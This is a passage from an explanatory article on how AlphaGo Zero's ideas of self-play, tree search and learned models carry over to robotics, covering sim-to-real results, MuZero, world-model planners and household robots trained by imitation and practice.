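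With the learned policy, the real robots walked 181% faster than with hand-programmed movements, turned 302% faster and kicked the ball 34% faster. The policy also learned to anticipate the ball and block shots, which nobody had programmed. The speeds show that the movements still worked on hardware, and the blocking suggests that some tactics did too. But these figures don't show how well the robots would do against another laboratory's team. The robots also relied on a motion-capture system to locate the ball and the other player.

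The largest experiment ran entirely in simulation. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple had copies of one driving policy share roads for a total of 1.6 billion kilometers. The copies competed for space but all lost from a crash, so they were partly opponents and partly partners. The policy learned without any human driving data and achieved the best results on three standard driving tests, including some that use recordings of real traffic. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

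The driving policy had trained only with copies of itself, but it could cope with traffic that people had produced, at least in software. This answers the worry that self-play might leave players helpless among people. However, the policy received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of having to find them in camera images, and the study did not test it in a real car. It is unknown how well the 17.5-year figure would hold in rain, or with worn tires or a dirty lens.

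In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) tested self-play on a physical game called KLASK. Each player moves a magnet under a small board to steer a striker on top, and tries to knock a ball into the other's goal. Their machine costs under $2,500 and has motors on both sides. The policy trained in simulation against its own past versions, most often recent ones. Training only against the best past version was unstable because the opponents were too similar.

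Rewarding only goals, the equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's +1 and −1, also gave disappointing results, and the players became passive. Ramachandran and colleagues had to add rewards for approaching the ball and moving it toward the opponent's goal, and then phase them out. Unlike Go players that move at random, KLASK players that move at random may wander around the board without either ever winning.

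The first policies failed on the real machine even though training had included domain randomization, because the simulated motors followed commands more exactly than the real ones could. Ramachandran and colleagues then recorded the real motors and trained a small neural network to imitate them. (They give the length of the recordings as 12.5 minutes in the main text and 23.2 in the appendix.) With this network in the simulator, the policy worked on the real machine straight away, even with randomization turned off. They conclude that accurate measurement mattered more than variety. But the ranges they list cover friction, bounce and the ball's mass, and leave out the motors' response. The experiment therefore shows only that randomizing the wrong properties doesn't help.

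On the real board, the robot defended, played shots off the walls and won one of ten short games against a recreational human player. It often chose the right direction for a shot but missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimeters.

Zhao and colleagues had two teams of robot cars compete to build a two-story structure from blocks and ramps, with only enough material for one team to finish. The teams took turns learning in simulation. Once one team was winning often enough, its policy stayed fixed until the other learned to counter it. One car learned to enter the other team's area and obstruct construction with a raised block, and the real cars did this too. Another learned to steal a block from the opponents' structure.

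The self-play here was mostly about strategy. Each car chose from eleven actions, such as moving forward or lifting a block, and hand-written routines handled awkward maneuvers. Timing still caused trouble, because all the cars in the training simulator finished each action together, whereas real cars finish at different times. In a more realistic simulator that included these timing differences, the share of contests that either team completed fell from 73% to 43%. Zhao and colleagues then ran more practice in the first simulator, starting from situations that had arisen in the realistic one. Combined with randomization, this raised the share to 67%. These percentages compare two simulators, although Zhao and colleagues call the result a sim-to-real improvement. For the physical cars, they give examples of behavior but no success rates.

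In all three projects that reached hardware, some tactics from self-play appeared on real robots. Whether the robots could carry out those tactics depended on how well the simulator matched their motors and timing, and more self-play wouldn't have fixed a poor match. The KLASK robot chose good shots but missed. Ace, which trained without a learning opponent, beat professionals, but Sony put far more engineering into it, so comparing the two results isn't a fair test of the training methods.

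### Why a plate is harder than a ball

A table tennis ball is easy to simulate. It is rigid, every official ball has the same size and weight, and it spends nearly all its time in the air, where gravity, drag and spin determine its path. It touches the racket for about a thousandth of a second. The racket's soft rubber is difficult to model, but Sony could measure this one kind of contact over thousands of shots and correct the simulation's error. Driving involves even less contact, because apart from its tires on the road, a car is supposed to touch nothing.

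A robot washing a plate is in constant contact with it. The grip, sponge, water and grease affect one another for several seconds, so an early error can grow. The robot also has to wash objects with other shapes, such as saucepans. As and colleagues note that simulators are more accurate for walking than for tasks with a lot of contact or complicated camera images. Their robot arm, trained in simulation, could find and reach a cube but often failed to grasp and lift it. The errors came mainly from the contact between gripper and cube and from the difference between simulated and real images.

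Marangola and colleagues measured how the gap varies between tasks. Their policies controlled a real arm using images from a camera on its wrist, after practising only in simulation:

| Task | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 99.7% | 100% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into position | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| Putting a peg in a hole with 2 mm clearance | 82.3% | 66.7% |

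The pushing task had almost the same simulated score as lifting, but it lost nearly 23 points on the real arm. A gripper closing around a cube tends to pull it into place, while a pushed block slides and turns depending on friction underneath it, which cameras can't detect. Each real-arm score comes from 20 or 30 attempts using the best of three training runs, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

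They also trained policies by a more common method, in which one policy learns the task with exact information about where everything is and a second learns to imitate it using only the camera. In simulation this did almost as well, with success rates of 93.6% for pushing and 78.5% for the peg, but on the real arm those rates fell to 30.0% and 23.3%. A policy can therefore score well in simulation and still fail on a real robot, and only tests on hardware will reveal this.

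The variety of objects in a home may be less of an obstacle than it was. In *ZeroBot*, Kapelyukh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a robot view an unfamiliar object from one angle. A generative model estimated the object's full three-dimensional shape, including the hidden side, and the robot practised with that shape in a simulator. After an average of two minutes' training, the robot succeeded in 87% of attempts at six real tasks, including sliding a bowl, grasping a tumbler by its handle and rolling a can up a ramp.

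But a person had to click on the object and specify where it should go, and the system assumed a single rigid object against a still background. It also gave every object the same mass, which works for an empty bowl, but a full one would spill. Cloth is harder still. A heaped towel has an enormous number of possible folds, most of them hidden, and its shape changes whenever the robot touches it, so any earlier guess about the shape is out of date. Real homes combine all these difficulties, and these laboratory bench tests don't measure how often household robots succeed there.

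### Finding an opponent for the dishes

Housework also lacks an opponent, and some researchers have tried to create one. In *asymmetric self-play*, one agent sets tasks for another. Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed this in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), where they called the agents Alice and Bob. Alice does something, and Bob then has to repeat it or undo it. If Alice takes time t_A and Bob takes time t_B, their rewards are:

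Alice: k · max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob: −k · t_B

The constant k sets the scale of Alice's reward. If Alice needs 5 steps and Bob needs 20, Alice earns 15k, but if they both need 20, she earns nothing. Alice therefore does best with tasks that are quick for her but slow for Bob, and has to find new ones as Bob improves. A person doesn't need to set the tasks.

OpenAI applied the idea to a simulated robot arm in *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation* (2021). Alice moved objects around on a table, and the arrangement she left became Bob's goal. Bob started with the objects where Alice had found them. Every goal was possible because Alice had just achieved it, and if Bob failed, he could learn by imitating her demonstration. After training, Bob could also stack blocks and set a table without having been trained on those tasks.

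Tidying up seems well suited to this, because Alice can take the cups out of the cupboard and Bob can put them back, without anyone having to reset the kitchen. The method would work less well for tasks that can't be reversed. If Alice breaks a glass, Bob can't undo it. If he only has to repeat what she did, he can break a second glass, but that isn't a useful skill.

Alice also has no incentive to choose useful tasks. Balancing a fork on the rim of a cup might keep Bob busy for a long time and teach him little about loading a dishwasher. In Go, the opponent's goal is to win the game, so anything that beats the opponent is worth learning. For housework, someone would have to steer Alice toward the arrangements people actually want, which would bring back some of the human work that self-play was meant to remove.

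OpenAI's experiments also used rigid objects and ran entirely in simulation, so the agents had no way to correct errors in the simulator's physics. Alice might even learn to set tasks that are hard only because of such an error.

### Practising on the real robot afterwards

A robot can discover such errors only by touching real things. But when a robot trained in simulation simply continues training on the hardware, it often gets worse. To find out why, As and colleagues carried out more than 100 training runs on three kinds of robot.

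Value estimates learned in the simulator may overrate an action that works badly in reality. Training then makes the policy choose that action more often, which takes the robot into less familiar situations, where the estimates are even worse. As and colleagues call this a "downward spiral", and it can destroy skills the policy learned in the simulator. A real robot also has far fewer results than AlphaGo Zero had for correcting its value estimates.

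To fix this, they update the policy only once for every 20 updates of the value estimates, so that the estimates have time to adjust to the real world. At first, half of the training examples also come from earlier experience, and that share gradually falls to zero. With the usual method of updating the policy and value estimates together, none of the three robots improved.

With the slower method, the arm that had often failed to lift the cube succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes of real practice, including resetting time. A model race car that had kept overshooting its parking place learned to stop more accurately. Ten minutes is very little compared with the 47 years a robot would need to repeat a five-minute household task as many times as AlphaGo Zero played Go. So little real practice was enough because most of the trial and error had already happened in simulation.

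Lifting one cube is far simpler than emptying a sink, and a person still had to watch for accidents and reset the robot between attempts.

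## Planning ahead when the rules are not known exactly

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from tree search, but most of the robots that practised in simulation turned sensor readings into movements without looking ahead. Researchers have since applied tree search to mathematics, where the rules are still exact, and to video games and robot arms, where a program has to learn them.

### Exact rules without a board

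Matrices are rectangular grids of numbers, and computers multiply them constantly. The standard method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7, and applying it twice lets you multiply two 4×4 matrices with 49. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for methods that use fewer multiplications into a single-player game and trained AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program based on AlphaZero, to play it.

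The game starts with a three-dimensional block of ones and zeros that records which numbers from two matrices to multiply together and where to add each product. On each move, the player chooses three short lists of whole numbers. The program multiplies the lists together to make another block and subtracts it from the current one. Each move stands for one multiplication and loses the player one point. The player wins by reducing the block to all zeros, and the list of moves is then a correct method for multiplying any two matrices of that size.

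AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, though just in arithmetic limited to the numbers 0 and 1. In ordinary arithmetic, it needed 76 multiplications for a 4×5 matrix and a 5×5 one, where the previous best method took 80. It had more than 10¹² possible moves at each step, so it searched over a sample of them. It also learned from worked examples, which are easy to make even though these puzzles are very hard to solve. A computer picks lists of numbers at random, builds blocks from them, and adds up the blocks to make a puzzle whose solution is those lists.

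AlphaProof, which DeepMind also based on AlphaZero, plays a similar one-player game with mathematical proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The position is the list of facts known so far and goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short line of text that tells Lean to apply a step of reasoning, and AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses. It wins when Lean accepts the complete proof. Lean can also save a half-finished proof and return to it, so the search can go back to earlier positions as easily as it could in Go.

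Go always starts from an empty board, but a program meant to prove many theorems needs many starting points. To supply them for AlphaProof, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical English into some 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were presumably wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could also learn from trying to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, AlphaProof had a network that was first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs.

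At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof then took two to three days to solve each of the three, practising on variants of the problem during that time. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal.

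General-purpose language models have overtaken this line of work within two years, though their proofs still need to be checked. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested them on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers and counted only proofs or disproofs that passed verification. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them and GPT-5.5 settled 26%. AlphaProof Nexus, a later DeepMind system, had settled 9% at a similar cost.

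Neither game has a board or an opponent, and the choice of moves is far wider than in Go. Yet both suit this kind of learning, because a computer can work out exactly what each move does and whether the player has won. The important factor is therefore whether a problem has an exact checker, and board games are just the most familiar problems that do. Lean can check that a proof is correct, but nobody has written a program that can check with the same certainty that a glass is clean.

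### MuZero learns its own model

Two years after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's MuZero came close to learning the rules for itself, as Hassabis had thought possible. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search with three functions, all of them neural networks:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

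(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The first function, h, turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a large set of numbers. For a kitchen robot, the observations would be recent camera images. The second, g, takes a hidden state and an action, such as squeezing a little harder, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third, f, gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaGo Zero's network does. The search uses g wherever AlphaGo Zero applies the rules of the game.

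To train the functions, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play and feeds the next five real actions into g, one after another. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real reward, the predicted value with how things later turned out, and the predicted move probabilities with those from the search at that point. Training adjusts all three functions together to reduce the differences.

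MuZero predicts reward, value and policy rather than the next image. Its hidden state needn't resemble the real situation, as long as it leads to good predictions of those three. Earlier programs often did predict images, and Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that most of the effort went into irrelevant detail. A model that predicts a whole kitchen scene, for example, has to get the pattern on the tiles right, even though the pattern doesn't affect what happens to a glass.

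If a household robot's reward counts only glasses in the rack, nothing in this training makes the model's hidden state record whether a rim is chipped. Someone who later starts to care about chips would have to retrain the model, whereas a model that predicts images could be used for the new goal unchanged.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and became slightly stronger in Go with a smaller network. It also learned 57 Atari games from the screen, and beat the best earlier program, which used no model, on 42 of them. MuZero had to do without the rules only when it looked ahead. The real game still enforced them, supplied the legal moves for the current position and reported the result.

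MuZero also needed 20 billion frames of play for each Atari game, which is more than ten years at 60 frames a second. A second version, which reran its search on old recordings to get better training targets, needed only 200 million frames, or about 39 days. Its median score was roughly a third of the first version's, but still seven times that of the human testers. Reusing old recordings would suit robots, because new experience is hard for them to collect.

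MuZero's model predicts a single outcome for each action. If the same squeeze sometimes holds a wet glass and sometimes drops it, one prediction can't describe both outcomes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a successor, Stochastic MuZero, handles this by splitting each step in two. The model first predicts the situation just after the action, and then the different outcomes that could follow by chance.

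### Searching over continuous movements

The search in Go keeps separate counts and averages for every legal move, which is impossible for a robot arm whose joints move continuously.

If the search drew a new movement every time, it would almost never try the same movement twice, and the visit-count rule would stop working. Suppose it draws 1,600 slightly different grips and tries each once. Every grip, good or bad, has a visit count of 1 and so gets a probability of 1/1,600 in the training target. The network would learn only what it already tended to do. The average values would be no better, since each would rest on a single estimate.

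Eric Jang says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a language model can continue a line of reasoning in so many ways that the search is unlikely to sample the same continuation again. He is more careful about robots and other continuous problems, saying that many people have tried to adapt the method and that it still seems difficult.

*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) offers one way around the problem. Its program, Sampled MuZero, draws a fixed number of actions, K, when it first reaches a position, and from then on chooses only among those. With K = 20 and 1,600 simulations, each action at the root gets 80 visits on average, which makes the visit counts informative again.

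If an arm has seven joints with 11 settings each, the network can draw its samples by giving each joint its own list of 11 probabilities and picking one setting per joint. This takes 77 probabilities, rather than one for each of the 19.5 million combinations.

The selection rule needs a correction. If the policy rates a firm grip four times as likely as a loose one, the firm grip will also turn up about four times as often among the samples. Using the policy's probability as the prior would then count the same preference twice. Sampled MuZero uses this prior instead:

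P̂(a) ∝ (share of the K draws that gave a) × π(a) / β(a)

π is the policy and β is the distribution the program draws from. If it draws from the policy, π and β cancel, and each action's prior is its share of the draws. A grip drawn 4 times in 20 gets a prior of 0.2. With continuous movements, almost no movement is drawn twice, so all the samples start with about the same prior and the search selects among them by value.

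Hubert and colleagues first tested sampling moves on Go, where they could compare it with a search over every move. Sampling 50 of the 362 moves was nearly as good. They then trained simulated humanoids, including one with 56 controls that learned to run past walls and over gaps. It needed less than a tenth of the practice earlier methods used.

All of these bodies were simulated, and the results were fragile. In a set of tests that adds delays, missing sensor readings and other problems found in real machines, a humanoid scored 289 under the mildest conditions, 109 under the middle ones and 1.2 under the harshest. Rival methods did no better at the harshest level.

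The search also can't choose a movement that it never sampled. If one in twenty movements sampled from the policy is good enough, 20 samples will include at least one good movement 64% of the time, and 50 samples will do so 92% of the time. Sampling therefore works well only once the policy is decent, which is one reason to start a robot off with human examples.

### How quickly errors add up

Looking ahead in a learned model raises an obvious worry. Suppose the model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that it gets 200 steps in a row right is then:

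0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

By this calculation, a plan as long as a game of Go would fail seven times out of eight, and a plan covering the 3,000 decisions in five minutes of dishwashing would almost certainly fail.

The calculation is much too pessimistic for MuZero, which never has to predict 200 steps in a row. It searches some way ahead, uses its value estimate in place of the rest, makes one real move, and then searches again from a fresh observation, so an error in one search doesn't carry over into the next. The same 99% per step gives a 95% chance of no error over five steps, the length it trains on.

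Most errors also don't matter, though the calculation assumes that any wrong prediction ruins the plan. MuZero only has to rank the available actions sensibly. If it overrates all of them by the same amount, it still picks the best one.

Even so, errors in the model limit what search can add. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched for 10 seconds instead of the 0.1 seconds it had in training, and it did about as well as a search that used the real rules. In the Atari games, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect was because the model was less accurate there. Search also mattered less in those games, since MuZero played them well with a single simulation, which amounts to following its policy.

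A search looks for the action with the highest predicted value, so it tends to favor actions that the model overrates. If the model wrongly predicts that two fingertips will hold a wet glass, a plan that uses two fingertips will look quick and easy. When MuZero's model makes a similar error in a game, MuZero tries the move, records the failure and corrects the model. A robot can learn the same way, but it would break a glass each time.

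### Robots that learn or plan in a learned model

The Dreamer algorithm trains a model on recorded experience, trains a policy on sequences that the model generates, and then collects more experience. *DayDreamer* (2022) applied it with the same settings to four physical robots, which learned walking, handling objects or navigation from scratch without a simulator. One of them, a wheeled robot, learned to reach a goal using only camera images. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats this as an early demonstration that the approach works outside simulation.

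DayDreamer's model learned from the robot's experience, so it could capture the friction of that particular floor, which a hand-built simulator would have to approximate. But Dreamer's policy is trained beforehand and responds directly to what it observes, without running a tree search before it acts.

More recent projects use models that generate video, often called "world models", and a few run a tree search in them. In *WorldPlanner*, Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2025) had a person steer a robot arm for about four hours, pushing things around on a table with no particular task. They used the recordings to train one network to predict the next camera image after an action, and another to suggest movements like the person's. The image model took about three days to train on a single desktop graphics card. Its predictions stayed close to reality for 64 steps, or about 11 seconds.

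The tree search works much as it does in Go, except that the moves are short bursts of movement and the positions are predicted images. The search considers only movements that the second network suggests. This keeps it close to situations in the image model's training data, where the model is less likely to predict things that wouldn't happen. The score is either the object's distance from its target or the output of a network trained on videos to recognize progress.

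The main test was to push a T-shaped block to the center of a board from 100 different starting positions. Khorrambakht and colleagues compared their planner with two policies that had learned by imitating demonstrations:

| Method | Within 2.5 cm of the target | Within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, progress score learned from video | 69% | 97% |
| Tree search, distance score | 52% | 91% |
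| Imitation (diffusion policy) | 49% | 88% |
| Imitation (ACT) | 32% | 60% |

These percentages come from tests in the image model, which served as the simulator for all four methods. This favors the planner, because it was tested in the same model it used to search for plans. If a block slides too easily in the model, a plan that relies on this will succeed in the test but fail on a real table. Khorrambakht and colleagues show three runs on the physical arm, which is enough to establish that such plans can work but not how often they do.

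The planner is also slow. It takes just under five minutes on average to find a plan, which covers up to about a minute of movement. While carrying out the plan, the arm stops after every 0.4 seconds of motion to compare the real scene with the predicted one and adjust, which takes a couple of seconds of computing. Thirty seconds of pushing would therefore need about two and a half minutes of additional computing. Larger models can be even slower. Khorrambakht and colleagues cite an experiment with Cosmos, a large general-purpose video model, in which choosing a single step took up to several minutes.

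A robot could plan how to load a dishwasher at this speed, since dirty plates can wait five minutes, but it couldn't react to a plate that starts to slip. The code wasn't optimized and ran on one graphics card, so the planning times should come down, but they are still far from the fraction of a second a robot would have to catch a falling glass.

The planner's greatest strength is its flexibility. With the same image model and a different score, it could arrange three cubes or move just one. It also planned how to push a loose chain into a given shape, and found two quite different ways to do it from the same starting position. The match with the target shape got worse as the problems got longer, as we would expect if errors accumulated.

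Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-Reasoner*, use look-ahead to correct a robot that already has some skill. They start from a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Their program takes the movement this network proposes and gathers similar ones from demonstrations. A learned model predicts the image that each would lead to, and another network scores the images for progress. The arm then makes a blend of the two recommendations:

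movement = 0.6 × (network's proposal) + 0.4 × (search's choice)

If the network proposes moving 10 millimeters to the right and the search selects 15, the robot averages the two and moves its arm about 12. The search considers only movements close to the network's proposal, so the robot should not end up averaging a path to the left of a cup with one to the right, which could send the arm into the cup.

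Guo and colleagues recorded ten failures per task to help train the predicting model. A model trained only on examples of cups being stacked properly cannot predict that a cup will fall off.

Guo and colleagues tested the program on a real arm with five tasks, such as stacking cups and putting grapes in a basket, and gave each task 20 attempts. With OpenVLA, an openly available network, the success rate rose from 22% to 41%. With π0-FAST, a stronger commercial one, it rose from 64% to 74%. Each of these rates comes from 100 attempts, so the first gain is very unlikely to be luck, but the second could be. The hardest task, stacking two cups on a third, went from 5% to 15% with OpenVLA. They don't report how long the search takes, but they run it only at some steps to save computing.

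This kind of robot planning is developing quickly, so the success rates and times from 2025 are best treated as early figures. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists many newer systems, including Ctrl-World, a video model for controlling robot arms. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) presents another motion planner.

### Whether this is AlphaGo Zero's search

Both 2025 systems search a tree of possible futures, and both borrow the idea of balancing promising moves against neglected ones. The resemblance to AlphaGo Zero is only partial:

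| System | What predicts the next position | Visit counts | Does the policy learn from the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules of Go | Real | Yes |
| MuZero | Learned model | Real | Yes |
| WorldPlanner | Learned video model | Real | No |
| VLA-Reasoner | Learned video model | Estimated from how common a movement is in the demonstrations | No |

The last column matters most because AlphaGo Zero improved by learning from its searches, whereas the robot planners discard the results of theirs. WorldPlanner needs another five minutes for the next T-shaped block, however many it has pushed before. Khorrambakht and colleagues mention that one could train a policy on the plans, but chose to have the arm follow each plan directly.

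Computing power is probably not the obstacle. If a graphics card takes five minutes to make a plan, 1,000 of them could make as many plans in 17 days as AlphaGo Zero played games in its three-day run, without anyone having to reset a kitchen or sweep up glass.

The problem is scoring, because robot tasks lack the exact rules that determine the score in Go. In WorldPlanner's best version, one network estimates progress from images that another network generates. A policy trained on millions of such searches would learn the errors of both networks, and only trials on a real arm could reveal them.

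## How household robots are taught now and how well they work

The robots that now fold laundry and load dishwashers learned mostly by copying people. Engineers start with a network already trained on pictures and text from the web, train it on recordings of people steering robots, and then usually train it further on one task. Some companies add a stage in which the robot practises and learns from its own results, which is the closest to how AlphaGo Zero learned.

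### From pictures and words to movements

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It can, for example, point out the drying rack in a photograph of a kitchen. A vision-language-action model outputs robot movements. In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, which it made by training a vision-language model to generate robot actions directly. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls this the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics, after the 2020 model that first showed researchers how much a single language model could do.

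A company can't record robots handling every kind of mug, but the web already has pictures and descriptions of most of them. It has very little on how to move an arm, so that part comes from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task, sometimes hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands. Training then adjusts the policy π to make the person's movements more probable:

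maximize E[log π(a | o, ℓ)]

Here o is what the robot observes, ℓ is the written instruction and a is what the person did. The formula used to train AlphaGo Zero's policy is very similar, except that the targets came from the tree search instead of a person's actions.

The network usually outputs a short sequence of commands, called an action chunk, instead of one command at a time. A robot that takes 50 commands a second needs 15,000 for five minutes of dishwashing. If each chunk lasted a second, the network would make only 300 decisions, about as many as in a long game of Go.

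### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence, Sergey Levine's company, has described its models in unusual detail. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that runs wheeled robots with two arms, two-fingered grippers and four cameras. The most relevant training data was about 400 hours of such robots doing chores in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including arms fixed to tables, laboratory robots, and web pictures with captions or questions.

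When π0.5 receives an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink", it first writes itself a smaller one, such as "pick up the plate", and then chooses movements to carry it out:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) × π(a | o, ℓ̂)

The symbol ℓ̂ stands for the smaller instruction. Choosing that instruction is a kind of planning, but the model doesn't use tree search, because it doesn't compare the likely results of different instructions before picking one. People taught the model to do this partly by steering the robot with words, choosing one short command after another until the room was clean.

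To produce a movement, the network starts from random numbers and turns them into joint positions, a technique called flow matching. In training, the program mixes a person's movement a with random noise ω:

mixture = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ω

The number τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real movement). The network learns to estimate the difference between movement and noise from the mixture. If the person turned a joint to 10 degrees and the noise is −6, the difference is 16. On the robot, the network starts at −6 and reaches 10 in ten steps of 1.6 degrees. The network doesn't need a list of legal moves, and it can produce different movements from different noise. If demonstrators went around a cup on different sides, the robot can therefore pick one side instead of averaging them.

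Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data, with ten attempts at each task. The tasks included putting dishes in the sink, items in drawers and clothes in a laundry basket, and mostly took two to five minutes. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. This partial credit makes it hard to tell how often the robot finished a task. A robot that always leaves one dish in five on the counter averages 80%, as does one that finishes the job eight times out of ten and otherwise does nothing.

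They also varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of examples the same. In mock kitchens and bedrooms, performance generally improved with more places. With 104, the model did about as well as a control that had trained in the test rooms. This is good evidence that a robot doesn't always need training in the kitchen where it will work. Without the other data, though, even a model trained in the test rooms did much worse.

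### Human corrections and Go searches

A robot that only copies people has trouble recovering from its own mistakes, because good demonstrations rarely include mistakes. Suppose a task takes 300 steps, and at each step the robot has a 0.1% chance of ending up in a situation it doesn't recognize. If it never recovers, it will spend an average of about 41 steps in such situations. If it recovers at the next step, the average is 0.3.

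The DAgger method deals with this by having an expert correct the robot in the situations it gets into, much as AlphaGo Zero's search replaces the network's moves with better ones. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang gave the example of a self-driving car that has veered off the road but can still take a correct next action.

Jang adds that the situations should be ones the policy could plausibly reach. A robot benefits from learning what to do when a gust of wind pushes it or one tire has less grip than the other. Corrections for situations it will never face waste the network's capacity.

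The comparison has limits, because the search in Go corrects every move in a fraction of a second and improves as the network does. A person corrects a robot only now and then, and doesn't get better at it just because the robot has improved. When Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used human corrections to train Physical Intelligence's next model, in *π∗0.6*, they also found that taking over from a moving robot is disruptive, and that even expert operators can't do it with consistent quality or fix subtle faults such as slowness. The team therefore relied on corrections for large mistakes and on practice for the details.

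### A score for chores

Practice requires a score, and a tidy room has no equivalent of a won game. Amin and colleagues had people watch each attempt and judge its quality in several respects, then combined those judgments into a single label, success or failure. The reward r at each step follows from that label and the time taken:

- 0 at the last step if the attempt succeeded
- −C at the last step if it failed, where C is a large constant
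- −1 at every other step

A robot that succeeds after 8,000 steps, or 160 seconds, scores about −8,000. One that drops the shirt and fails after 1,000 steps scores about −1,000 − C. If C is less than about 7,000, the quick failure scores higher than the slow success.

The same formula works for folding a shirt, making coffee or clearing a table, because only the human judgment changes. In one experiment, Amin and colleagues counted a T-shirt as folded only if the collar was centered and facing up. The robot had often left the collar facing down, but after two rounds of practice with 600 attempts each, it met the stricter standard 97% of the time, without corrections or new demonstrations.

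Those 1,200 attempts lasted at most 67 hours in total, not counting the time to reset the shirt. AlphaGo Zero played about 4,000 times as many games in three days. The robot needed so little practice because it could already fold shirts and had only one fault to fix.

A human label also has an obvious weakness. If nobody checks whether the robot scratched the table, scratching the table costs it nothing.

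### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a blog post about the same model, compares the training to learning to assemble boxes. Someone shows you the basics, a coach corrects your mistakes, and then you practise until it becomes second nature. The company calls its method Recap. For each task, it works like this:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. An operator takes over in some of the attempts, and people label each one as a success or a failure.
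2. A separate network learns from all the attempts so far to estimate the value of each moment, which is minus the number of steps left until success.
3. The program uses those estimates to mark which actions went better than expected.
4. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with those marks included. When the robot later does the task, the program asks it for actions of the better kind.

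Researchers call the amount by which an action beats expectations its advantage. Over N steps it is:

A = (rewards over the N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the network estimates that a half-folded shirt needs another 1,000 steps, so V is −1,000. Fifty steps later, V is −900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot had instead lost hold of a sleeve and V had fallen to −1,200, the advantage would be −250. An action gets a positive mark if its advantage is above a threshold set for the task, and human corrections always get a positive mark.

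These marks give the robot feedback throughout an attempt, not just on whether it succeeded at the end. AlphaGo Zero's search gave more thorough feedback by comparing alternative moves from the same position. Recap can be used to mark only what the robot or its operator did, so a better way to hold the sleeve can't be marked if nobody has tried it.

Amin and colleagues tested the method on laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes, and trained a specialist model for each. For espresso and the hardest laundry item, a button-up shirt, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached at least 90% on everything except the varied laundry. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

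How the data was used also mattered. When Amin and colleagues applied two established reinforcement-learning methods to the same attempts, neither improved much on the starting model. Throughout, people still labelled the results, stepped in when things went wrong and reset the scene.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a single later model matched the specialists on all these tasks without separate training for each. It had learned from the specialists' practice attempts, which were labeled for speed and quality. It could also fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms that had never appeared in the folding data. It succeeded as often as experienced operators did when they first steered those arms through the task.

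A robot running Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model made a few false starts when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then used the spoken instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, and the robot did the task without help. This didn't require anyone to steer its arms through a new demonstration. The company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in the training data, plus some related data from another arm, so the appliance wasn't completely new, but the robot had combined what it knew in a new way.

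### What robots can do, task by task

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on autonomous robots and rates the best robot at each task on a five-step scale: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. None of the six household tasks had reached pilot deployment by February 2026.

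| Task | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
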